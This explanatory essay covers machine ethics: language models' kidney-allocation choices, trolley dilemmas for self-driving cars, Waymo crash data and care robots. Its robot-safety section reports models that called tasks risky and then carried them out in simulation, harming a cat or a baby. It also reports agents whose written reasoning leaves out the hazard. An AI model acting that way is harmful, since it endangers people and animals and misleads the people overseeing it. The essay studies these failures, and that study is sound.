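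People went against the majority in 17.3% of their answers, while eight of the models did so in 0.2% to 6.2% of theirs. But each model answered 60 times, whereas the human answers came from many different people, and a single person asked 60 times might be just as consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult one model repeatedly, so patients would face that model's spread of answers. That seems right, and it means that a view held by one person in six could disappear from the decisions.

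The more telling result is that the models rarely expressed indecision. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, human participants used it in nearly all the cases. The models hardly ever did, though Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the others. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most of them. A machine that is supposed to hand hard cases to a human must recognise which cases are hard, and these models gave almost no sign of doing so.

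Training helped only partly. The team trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions from 132 people, some with the coin option and some without. Without the coin option, the best model, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 58.0% to 76.7% accuracy in predicting further decisions by the same people, about the same as a simple decision tree (77.6%). With the option, the models learned to flip coins but not when. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

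### Judging a danger and acting on it

All of these studies record answers, but a robot has to act. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) compared current models' answers with their actions when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The 91 dangerous scenes include a lit stove, with an instruction to put a tissue box on it, and a microwave with a cat in the path of its door. None of the tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should refuse. The researchers disguised each instruction in three ways, for example by describing an object instead of naming it. In a separate test, they showed the models the same image and instruction and asked whether carrying it out would pose a safety risk.

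| Model | Called it risky when asked | Refused when acting | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77.7% | 10.6% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |
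| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |

In the remaining runs the robot failed at the task. Three weaker models failed so often that they did little harm.

A model's stated judgment was therefore a poor guide to how it acted. GPT-6 Luna called more of the instructions risky than any other model except Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it refused only about one in eight when acting. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar result from one earlier test, in which agents rejected only 5 to 10% of hazardous instructions.

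The gap is not quite a contradiction, because someone can think a task is risky and still try to do it carefully. GPT-6 Astra, for example, planned to keep clear of the cat and then hit it with the microwave door. The question about risk also draws attention to danger, while the instructions for controlling the robot did not mention safety. When Chang and colleagues added a reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings, refusals rose from 27.3% to 36.6% across the twelve models. The simulator also treats a dangerous arrangement as harm, so placing a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach counts as much as hitting a cat. Agents refused only 6.7% of these poisoning tasks.

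The results support adding a separate check. If Gemini 3.8 Flash had to answer the risk question before every task, and a "yes" blocked the task, it would have stopped nearly 99% of these instructions instead of 59%. But Chang and colleagues asked the question only about dangerous scenes, where a model that always answered yes would score 100%. A household robot that refused to close any microwave would be safe but useless, so anyone relying on such a check should first measure its false alarms.

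### Rewording the question

Disguising the instructions changed the overall results surprisingly little, with harm in 34.9 to 40.5% of runs compared with 37.5% for the plain wording. The stronger models could recognize the danger from the image regardless of the wording. When the instruction avoided naming the dangerous object, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra still refused at least 92% of the scenes they had refused before, while GPT-6 Luna refused 36% of theirs and Kimi K3 17%. In *Refusals That Bend*, Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) found that minor changes to the scene also reversed 20.2% of 846 refusals by Gemini Robotics ER 2, even though it was working under a written constitution.

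Language models' judgments seem less stable on moral trade-offs than on obvious dangers. In the kidney study, describing patient B before patient A changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference in 5 of the 14 cases, and presenting the cases in another order changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's in 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences never changed. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku could no longer see their earlier answers, they put age before drinking instead of the reverse. This is a problem because a patient's chance of a kidney should not depend on which patients the software considered earlier.

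Asking a model the same question several times gives some warning of whether its verdict will change when the question is reworded. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek V3 on 2,939 everyday conflicts and nearly 30,000 altered versions. The less consistent a model was on the original, the more likely an alteration was to reverse its verdict. But the correlation was only 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and 0.49 for DeepSeek, so a model can give the same answer every time and still change it when the wording changes.

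### Time to ask and reasons for the answer

A household robot can usually wait for a model's answer. In Chang and colleagues' tests, 88% of safety refusals came at the first step, before the arm had moved. A car has less time. Jindal and colleagues showed models videos of accidents and asked for the last moment at which someone could have prevented them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about ten metres in that time, which does not include the time the model takes to answer.

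Faster answers also tend to be less accurate. Jindal and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at recognising risks, while more thinking time made models safer. Takemoto gave the reasoning models half as many dilemmas because they took so long. A long constitution adds to the delay, and the winning one would take up more than half of the model's limit of 128,000 tokens, or word fragments, as given in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). The version of Gemini Robotics that runs without an internet connection is a motor-control model, so a robot that loses its connection might still be able to move but have nothing to consult about a dilemma. Scheutz's elder-care robot had the same problem when it could not reach its human supervisor.

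A language model can explain its answer in plain language, which seems an advantage over a planner that relies on numerical weights. Chang and colleagues had each agent write a short thought after choosing its actions, then sorted 1,224 harmful runs by what the thoughts contained. In 48.7% of them, the agent never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In another 16.3%, it noticed a danger and went ahead anyway. This was the most common pattern for Claude Fable 5.2, which placed medicine beside a baby while describing itself as "staying clear of the baby".

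These thoughts help find mistakes, but they do not establish why the robot acted. An agent that never mentions the cat may have overlooked it, or may have left it out of the explanation. Writing the reasoning before the action made little difference to the outcome, with harm in 41.0% of runs compared with 39.5% without it. HERA's explanations come from the same calculation as its verdicts, so they cannot leave out a condition that decided the case. A language model's explanation is more text from the same model, so citing rule 29 of a constitution does not prove that the rule changed what the robot did. An investigator could learn more by running the scene again without the cat, or without the rule, and checking whether the robot acts differently.

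## Where study conditions differ from operating conditions

Most dilemma studies depend on the researcher controlling what the scene contains and often what each action will do. In a simulator, for example, the researcher can easily remove a cat from a scene and run it again. A working car or robot has to detect what is in front of it, and its options change while it decides.

### What a car can know

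In the Moral Machine's scenes, the car recognises every character and foresees every death with complete certainty. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* notes that the designers acknowledged this limitation. Philosophers assume just as much certainty in their own cases. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* gives the example of the footbridge case, in which philosophers take it for granted that a person with a huge backpack would stop a trolley.

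In *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley* (2015), a blog post that Robohub republished, the lawyer Bryant Walker Smith asks how a car could immediately know what another driver will do, how many people are in the next vehicle, or how much harm a manoeuvre will cause. Automatic safety systems sometimes react to objects that do not exist and miss real ones. Smith suggests giving weight to general rules instead, such as slowing down, avoiding humans and staying in lane.

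Even a car that detects everything correctly needs crash data to predict injuries. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) proposes that a car in a dilemma should follow the traffic code, avoid endangering uninvolved people, and try to keep each person's expected harm below a threshold. Setting that threshold requires detailed data on collision severity, most of which is in private databases.

The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 is the best-known failure of classification. The experimental Uber car kept changing its label for her. LaCroix explains that it could not recognise a person and the bicycle she was pushing as two separate things, though much else also went wrong. A wrong label can also lead to a wrong prediction of how someone will move. For example, software may predict that a person will follow a lane if it labels her a vehicle, or stay where she is if it labels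 her debris.

No rule about dilemmas would have helped Herzberg, because the car was not choosing between her and anyone else. Perception also failed in 2016, in the first death of someone riding in a Tesla on "autopilot". According to Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, the car's sensors did not properly distinguish a white truck from the bright sky.

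The Moral Machine varied age, fitness and social status, but a car may be unable to tell apart even the groups that regulators want it to protect. *What should AI see?* (2022) discusses a set of perception classes in which the only relevant distinction is between "human" and "dynamic". The EU's expert group wanted cars to be able to take extra care around vulnerable people such as wheelchair users, which a car cannot do if it gives a wheelchair user and a jogger the same label.

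### Stopping, swerving and planning again

Dilemma studies usually offer two paths, each leading to a death. Nyholm reports two arguments that cars rarely face such a choice. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car going too fast to avoid a crash will not be able to make a meaningful choice in time. Rebecca Davnall argues that when a car is in working order and something is within its braking distance, braking hard is always safer than swerving.

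A rough calculation supports them at low speeds. Suppose the tyres can either slow the car or push it sideways at *a* = 8 metres per second squared, which is reasonable on a dry road. At speed *v*, the car needs

*v*² / 2*a* metres to stop

*v* × √(2*d* / *a*) metres to move sideways by *d* without braking

For a sideways movement of two metres, this gives the following distances.

| Speed | To stop | To move two metres sideways | Where it can swerve but not stop |
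|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 5.9 m | Nowhere |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 9.8 m | Between 9.8 and 12.1 m |
| 100 km/h | 48.2 m | 19.6 m | Between 19.6 and 48.2 m |

Below about 41 kilometres an hour, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop is also too close to swerve around it. On a wet road with half the grip, this threshold falls to about 29 kilometres an hour. Above the threshold, there is a range of distances at which the car could not stop but could still swerve, and this range grows quickly with speed. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car whose software plans ten times a second travels less than three metres between plans, so the software would have time to choose. Swerving that hard might well make the car skid, which is a good reason to follow Davnall's advice, but Himmelreich's argument does not rule out forced choices on fast roads.

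The car can also mix braking and steering. Suppose it is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour with a pedestrian ten metres ahead. Full braking reduces the impact speed to about 21 kilometres an hour. Full steering just misses the pedestrian, but takes the car towards the pavement at almost its original speed. A pair of drawings leaves out the many paths between these extremes, which carry different chances of injuring different people.

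A survey question also covers only one moment. A planner like Geisslinger's would choose an action about fifteen times in the last second and a half before an impact, and the pedestrian might jump clear after the fifth. This is a reason to prefer actions that keep other options open, such as braking, over ones that commit the car, such as mounting the pavement. But replanning can also go wrong, as it did when a rescue robot kept switching between two "humans".

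Earlier decisions may matter more than anything the car does in that second and a half. Robinson and colleagues quote the EU expert group's view that a car's conduct in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the car followed the group's main ethical and legal principles throughout the events leading to the crash. Nyholm describes a similar reaction from the novelist Dorothy Allison, who responded to philosophers' lifeboat cases by refusing to choose whom to save and asking why nobody had provided more boats.

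Her question is right for an engineer who still has time to add a boat, but it does not settle what a car should do when it can no longer stop. Robinson and colleagues point out that even simply braking is a policy that somebody has to defend.

### Where a moral rule would go

Many proposals assume a separate moral module that receives a finished description of the crash and returns a verdict. Himmelreich objects that trolley cases suit this top-down approach, while much of current AI consists of neural networks that learn without explicit rules. A car that learns to turn camera images directly into steering commands has no obvious place for a rule about whether to hit one person or five. It cannot easily learn such a rule from experience either, because crashes are rare in its training data, as LaCroix notes.

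In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan describe cars built only to avoid crashes as "dumbfounded" when every path probably leads to casualties. The word is misleading because such a car will still brake or steer. Its training, or some detail of how it compares paths, will determine whom it hits, even if nobody considered the result.

Himmelreich's objection is also weaker than it looks, because engineers do not have to build a system that learns the whole driving task end to end. The Munich planner contains an explicit formula for distributing risk, and EthicAR was trained to drive using one. Both rely on estimated probabilities of harm. Designers can therefore build moral weights into a car, but they cannot provide the certainty that many dilemma studies assume.

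### What trolley cases can still do

Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that the literature on the trolley problem is not a particularly good guide to the ethics of crashes. Its cases have known outcomes, while drivers and programmers deal with risks, a point the engineer Noah Goodall made independently. The literature also sets aside legal and moral responsibility, which come up immediately after a real crash. Google admitted partial responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus in 2016, Tesla denied all responsibility for the death that year, and Uber offered Herzberg's family a settlement.

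Frances Kamm and Antti Kauppinen observe that the people on the tracks in trolley cases are all equally innocent, whereas in traffic one person has often caused the danger and may be liable to bear more of it. Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez go furthest in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, calling the arguments about such cases too contrived to inform engineering or policy.

Keeling, replying to several of these critics, accepts for the sake of argument that cars will never face a trolley case. He compares the cases to the ideal gas law. No gas is ideal, but the law still describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases. Trolley cases can likewise isolate features that make an act right or wrong. If people reject killing one patient to save five, the amount of harm cannot be all that matters, however rare the situation is.

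He answers the point about risk by separating two problems for a designer, which are judging how good or bad each outcome is and choosing when several outcomes are possible. Trolley cases help with the first problem, and probabilities matter only in the second. He sees no point in discussing expected utility before settling what utility is.

The analogy with gases is useful but limited, because nobody can measure how far a real crash departs from a thought experiment in the way physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the law. Value and risk are also harder to separate than Keeling suggests. Most people think it wrong to kill an innocent pedestrian to save somebody an hour, or even to save thousands of people an hour each. Yet they accept a tiny chance of killing one on every car trip. If killing were so bad that no amount of convenience could outweigh it, multiplying that badness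 by a small probability would not make the trip acceptable. Trolley cases may show that the difference between killing and letting die matters without showing how much it matters when the risk is one in ten million.

Keeling agrees that algorithms such as Leben's, which take a trolley-style crash as input and return the permitted actions, assume knowledge that cars will not have and a top-down design that engineers do not normally use. He calls this objection decisive and gives up that use of the cases. He instead defends an account of which considerations matter, which engineers, philosophers and others can use when they design the car.

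Himmelreich also argues that programming cars is a political problem, because people disagree about moral principles and the resulting rules need broad acceptance. Keeling agrees that acceptance is necessary but denies that it is enough, since a society could agree on an immoral rule. Laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral arguments, and most people accept them. Keeling's view seems right, though people mostly agree about theft and murder, and they do not agree about how many lives a car may sacrifice.

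The objections therefore have different force against different uses of the cases.

| Use | Main objection | Does it succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a car what to do in a crash | The car does not know the outcomes and has more than two paths | Yes |
| Turning survey answers into numerical weights | People judged certain deaths, often without a neutral option | Yes, unless researchers also ask about risks |
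| Testing a general moral principle | Such crashes hardly ever happen | No |
| Finding features that may matter | Traffic adds fault, law and uncertainty | Only in part, because those features may still count |
| Settling the whole ethics of crashes | The cases leave out fault, law and uncertainty | Yes |

Some philosophers still draw practical advice from the cases. Lawlor (2022) defends the method against critics who he thinks misunderstand it, and uses it to argue against swerving. Hübner and White draw on early papers by Foot and Thomson to distinguish between involved and uninvolved people. Nyholm himself now thinks that the comparison with trolleys always helps at least indirectly, because listing the differences shows what matters in traffic.

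### Small risks across a fleet

A car can affect who lives and who dies without facing a forced choice. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) imagine a car driving in the middle lane between a truck and a cyclist. Moving slightly away from the truck shifts some risk onto the cyclist. The difference is negligible on one trip, but over millions of miles it will affect the number of deaths. They call this the statistical trolley problem and illustrate it with two programs that save the same number of lives.

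| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

A rule that minimises deaths cannot distinguish program A from program B. Both programs make each group safer than it was with human drivers, so neither group could complain of being worse off. But B reduces passenger deaths by 99% and cyclist deaths by only 5%. Germany's Ethics Commission suggested that a program might be fair to its eventual victims if it lowered everyone's risk equally. Reducing both groups' deaths by 80% would leave 16 passengers and 4 cyclists dead, which is almost the same result as program A.

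This is the strongest reply to the claim that moral choices in driving are too rare to matter. It does not validate the Moral Machine's numbers, and Awad and colleagues accept that their data do not solve the statistical version, though they think the data are a useful starting point. Someone who would save a cyclist from certain death may have no view on whether a car should give him another ten centimetres of space. Sebastian Krügel, who criticises the field's focus on unavoidable accidents, studies the question more directly by examining the safety distances that cars keep in regular traffic.

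### How often are cars forced to choose?

Nobody appears to have published a count of forced choices in a crash database. Existing studies sort crashes in other ways. Pokorny and Høye (2022) reviewed research based on California's official reports, which numbered 506 by August 2022. The studies consistently found that collisions involving self-driving cars were mostly low in severity and often rear-end.

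The largest relevant record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they have had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The expected and actual totals in the first two rows below follow from the crash reductions it publishes.

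| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crashes with motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo acknowledges limits to the comparison. Many crashes by human drivers go unreported to police, so the company adds an estimate for unreported injury crashes, although the true rate may vary between cities. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which probably makes its own cars look slightly worse by comparison. If it cannot get a police report in time, it lists the crash's severity as unknown. The benchmarks also exclude motorways, where the calculation above suggests that forced choices should be more common. These problems are far too small to explain the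 differences between Waymo's cars and human drivers.

Waymo's cars were involved in an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, regardless of fault. Few of these crashes look like dilemmas. Nearly half, 88 of 183, were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. In one official report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a Waymo was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, when a speeding SUV crossed two lanes and hit it from behind. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. In a similar report from Atlanta, also reproduced by The Machine Record, a passenger in a stationary Waymo reported a moderate injury. If a car steered into a wall and sacrificed its passenger, the crash would normally count as a single-vehicle crash, and Waymo had only two single-vehicle crashes with injuries.

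These figures put a rough ceiling on how often forced choices end in injury on city streets, but the ceiling is not very low. Suppose someone examined all Waymo's crashes over these 271 million miles and found no forced choice. By a standard statistical rule, an event that has not occurred in *n* miles could still have a true rate of about 3/*n*, which here is one in 90 million miles. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year. If all their cars drove themselves, that rate would produce over 30,000 forced choices annually. The real number could be far smaller, but Waymo's mileage is not enough to establish this.

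### Is the problem a myth?

Nyholm reports that representatives of the car and technology industries have complained about comparisons with the trolley problem, saying that crashes resembling it are very unlikely and that talking about them stifles innovation. *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018), published by the World Economic Forum, calls the necessary combination of circumstances "vanishingly unlikely" and adds that trolley-like collisions never appear in the news or in court decisions. It favours concentrating on the causes of ordinary road deaths, such as alcohol and texting, at a time when about 40,200 people a year were dying on American roads.

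Dilemmas are plausibly rare for any individual car, but "never" is too strong, because people have faced them. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* mentions a man whose forced choice between two bad options killed a bartender. The book *Driverless*, by Hod Lipson and Melba Kurman, uses his case as a warning to designers of self-driving cars.

A better argument concerns priorities, since an engineer who prevents ten ordinary crashes does more good than one who perfects the response to a dilemma that occurs once. Researchers who study dilemmas sometimes agree. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* acknowledges that its own scenarios largely exaggerate the decisions cars will face. It recommends studying how aggressively a car should drive in heavy traffic, or whether it may speed when a passenger is seriously ill. But rare dilemmas still require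 a policy. When an interviewer asked Mercedes in 2016 whom its cars would protect, the company had an answer. The rarity of dilemmas also has no bearing on the small risks that a car distributes on every trip.

### What investigators have found

American investigators have recently examined more ordinary failures. On 23 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl who was crossing mid-block near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The Santa Monica Daily Press reported that the crash happened at low speed, shortly after the car had dropped off a passenger. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an evaluation and recorded one injury. It noted that the crash happened during the school's normal drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

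The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, published its preliminary findings in March. According to Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026), the car detected the girl and braked heavily before hitting her, and investigators found no evidence of speeding. They were still examining how such systems anticipate pedestrians' sudden movements.

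This case is the closest real counterpart to Scheutz's boy with the ball, and it hardly resembles the Moral Machine. The car had no passenger to sacrifice, and the preliminary findings do not describe a choice between victims. The moral question is how slowly a car should pass a school when children might step out from behind parked vehicles. A human driver who kept to the speed limit might still be going too fast. A more cautious car would delay everybody a little on every school run, so the designer has to weigh that delay against a small risk to children.

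The other main investigation concerns cars that passed school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, but The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most known incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began examining the recall in November 2026 and that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

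In one incident in Austin, a Waymo car sent a request for help to a remote assistant in Michigan. Land Line reports that the assistant replied "No" and that the car then drove past a school bus while its stop arms were still out. Many proposals for moral machines would send difficult decisions to a human. In this case there was time to do so and no dilemma to resolve, but the human gave the wrong answer. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety specialist Philip Koopman expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

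### What operators publish and what they leave out

Waymo publishes a list that links its crash figures to individual reports in NHTSA's public data, so researchers can recalculate the figures. In a post about its first million driverless miles, the company said it had also published reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of collision avoidance, which it presented as evidence that its software can reduce injuries (Waymo, 2023). David Zuby, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, has praised Waymo's openness and said he hopes other companies will follow.

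Crash counts do not show how the software weighs one person's risk against another's. The official reports from Scottsdale and Atlanta describe the vehicles' positions, the collision and the injuries. They omit the paths the car considered and the risk it assigned to each, and the public versions also leave out the exact date and street. Those details would not matter for a stationary car, but an investigator would need them to tell whether a moving car had faced a forced choice. A count of injury crashes also misses every case in which a car endangered someone but nobody was hurt.

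Outcome data can still reveal some kinds of unfairness. If Waymo's software protected passengers by shifting risk onto everyone else, the improvement for pedestrians and cyclists should be much smaller than for the public as a whole. It is slightly larger, so the cars do not resemble program B. Whether a different balance would have saved more cyclists with little added harm to passengers cannot be determined from these figures.

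### Tests of ordinary competence

De Freitas, Smith and four co-authors proposed a more practical approach in a 2021 article, which Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas* summarises. People who pass a driving test are assumed to have enough common sense to behave ethically in situations the test did not include. De Freitas and colleagues argue that examiners should not assume this of self-driving cars and should test their common sense along with their knowledge of the road rules. They want cars to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable (SPRUCE).

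Most of these qualities are easier to test than a moral theory. A regulator testing EthicAR might repeatedly put a car behind the same slow cyclist, which would also show whether the car behaves the same way each time.

The criteria can conflict, however, as the case of the Austin school bus shows. Investigators found that six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus while it was stopped. A car that did what other drivers expected might also have passed, but the law required it to stop, and stopping would have protected children. "Reasonable" presumably favours stopping, but the examiner must then judge when a car should depart from local habits. Testing common sense therefore still requires moral judgments, though mostly ones that people find easy to agree on.

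Regulators have since set a similar standard, that of a careful and competent human driver, but without setting out the six criteria as a test. The school bus incidents suggest that regulators also need to repeat their tests after each software update, because a correction that works in one situation may fail in another.

### Robots away from the road

Care and rescue robots have no public record comparable to Waymo's. The evidence about how they handle moral conflicts still comes almost entirely from simulations, laboratory demonstrations and small user studies. For example, De Sanctis and colleagues' enforcer passed its generated tests, but it has not had months of use by patients in a busy rehabilitation centre. Very little is known about how often a care robot would face a refused dose, a conflict over privacy or a resident who says one thing and wants another.

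Such conflicts are probably much more common in a care home than forced choices are on the road, because residents refuse things every day. They also leave less evidence. A car crash damages a vehicle and usually leads to a report, but if a robot wrongly overrules a resident about her curtains, the only effect may be that she is annoyed. To learn how well the robots behave, operators would have to record refusals, overrides and calls to staff, and ask residents afterwards whether the robot had done the right thing. Those records would intrude on the residents' privacy.
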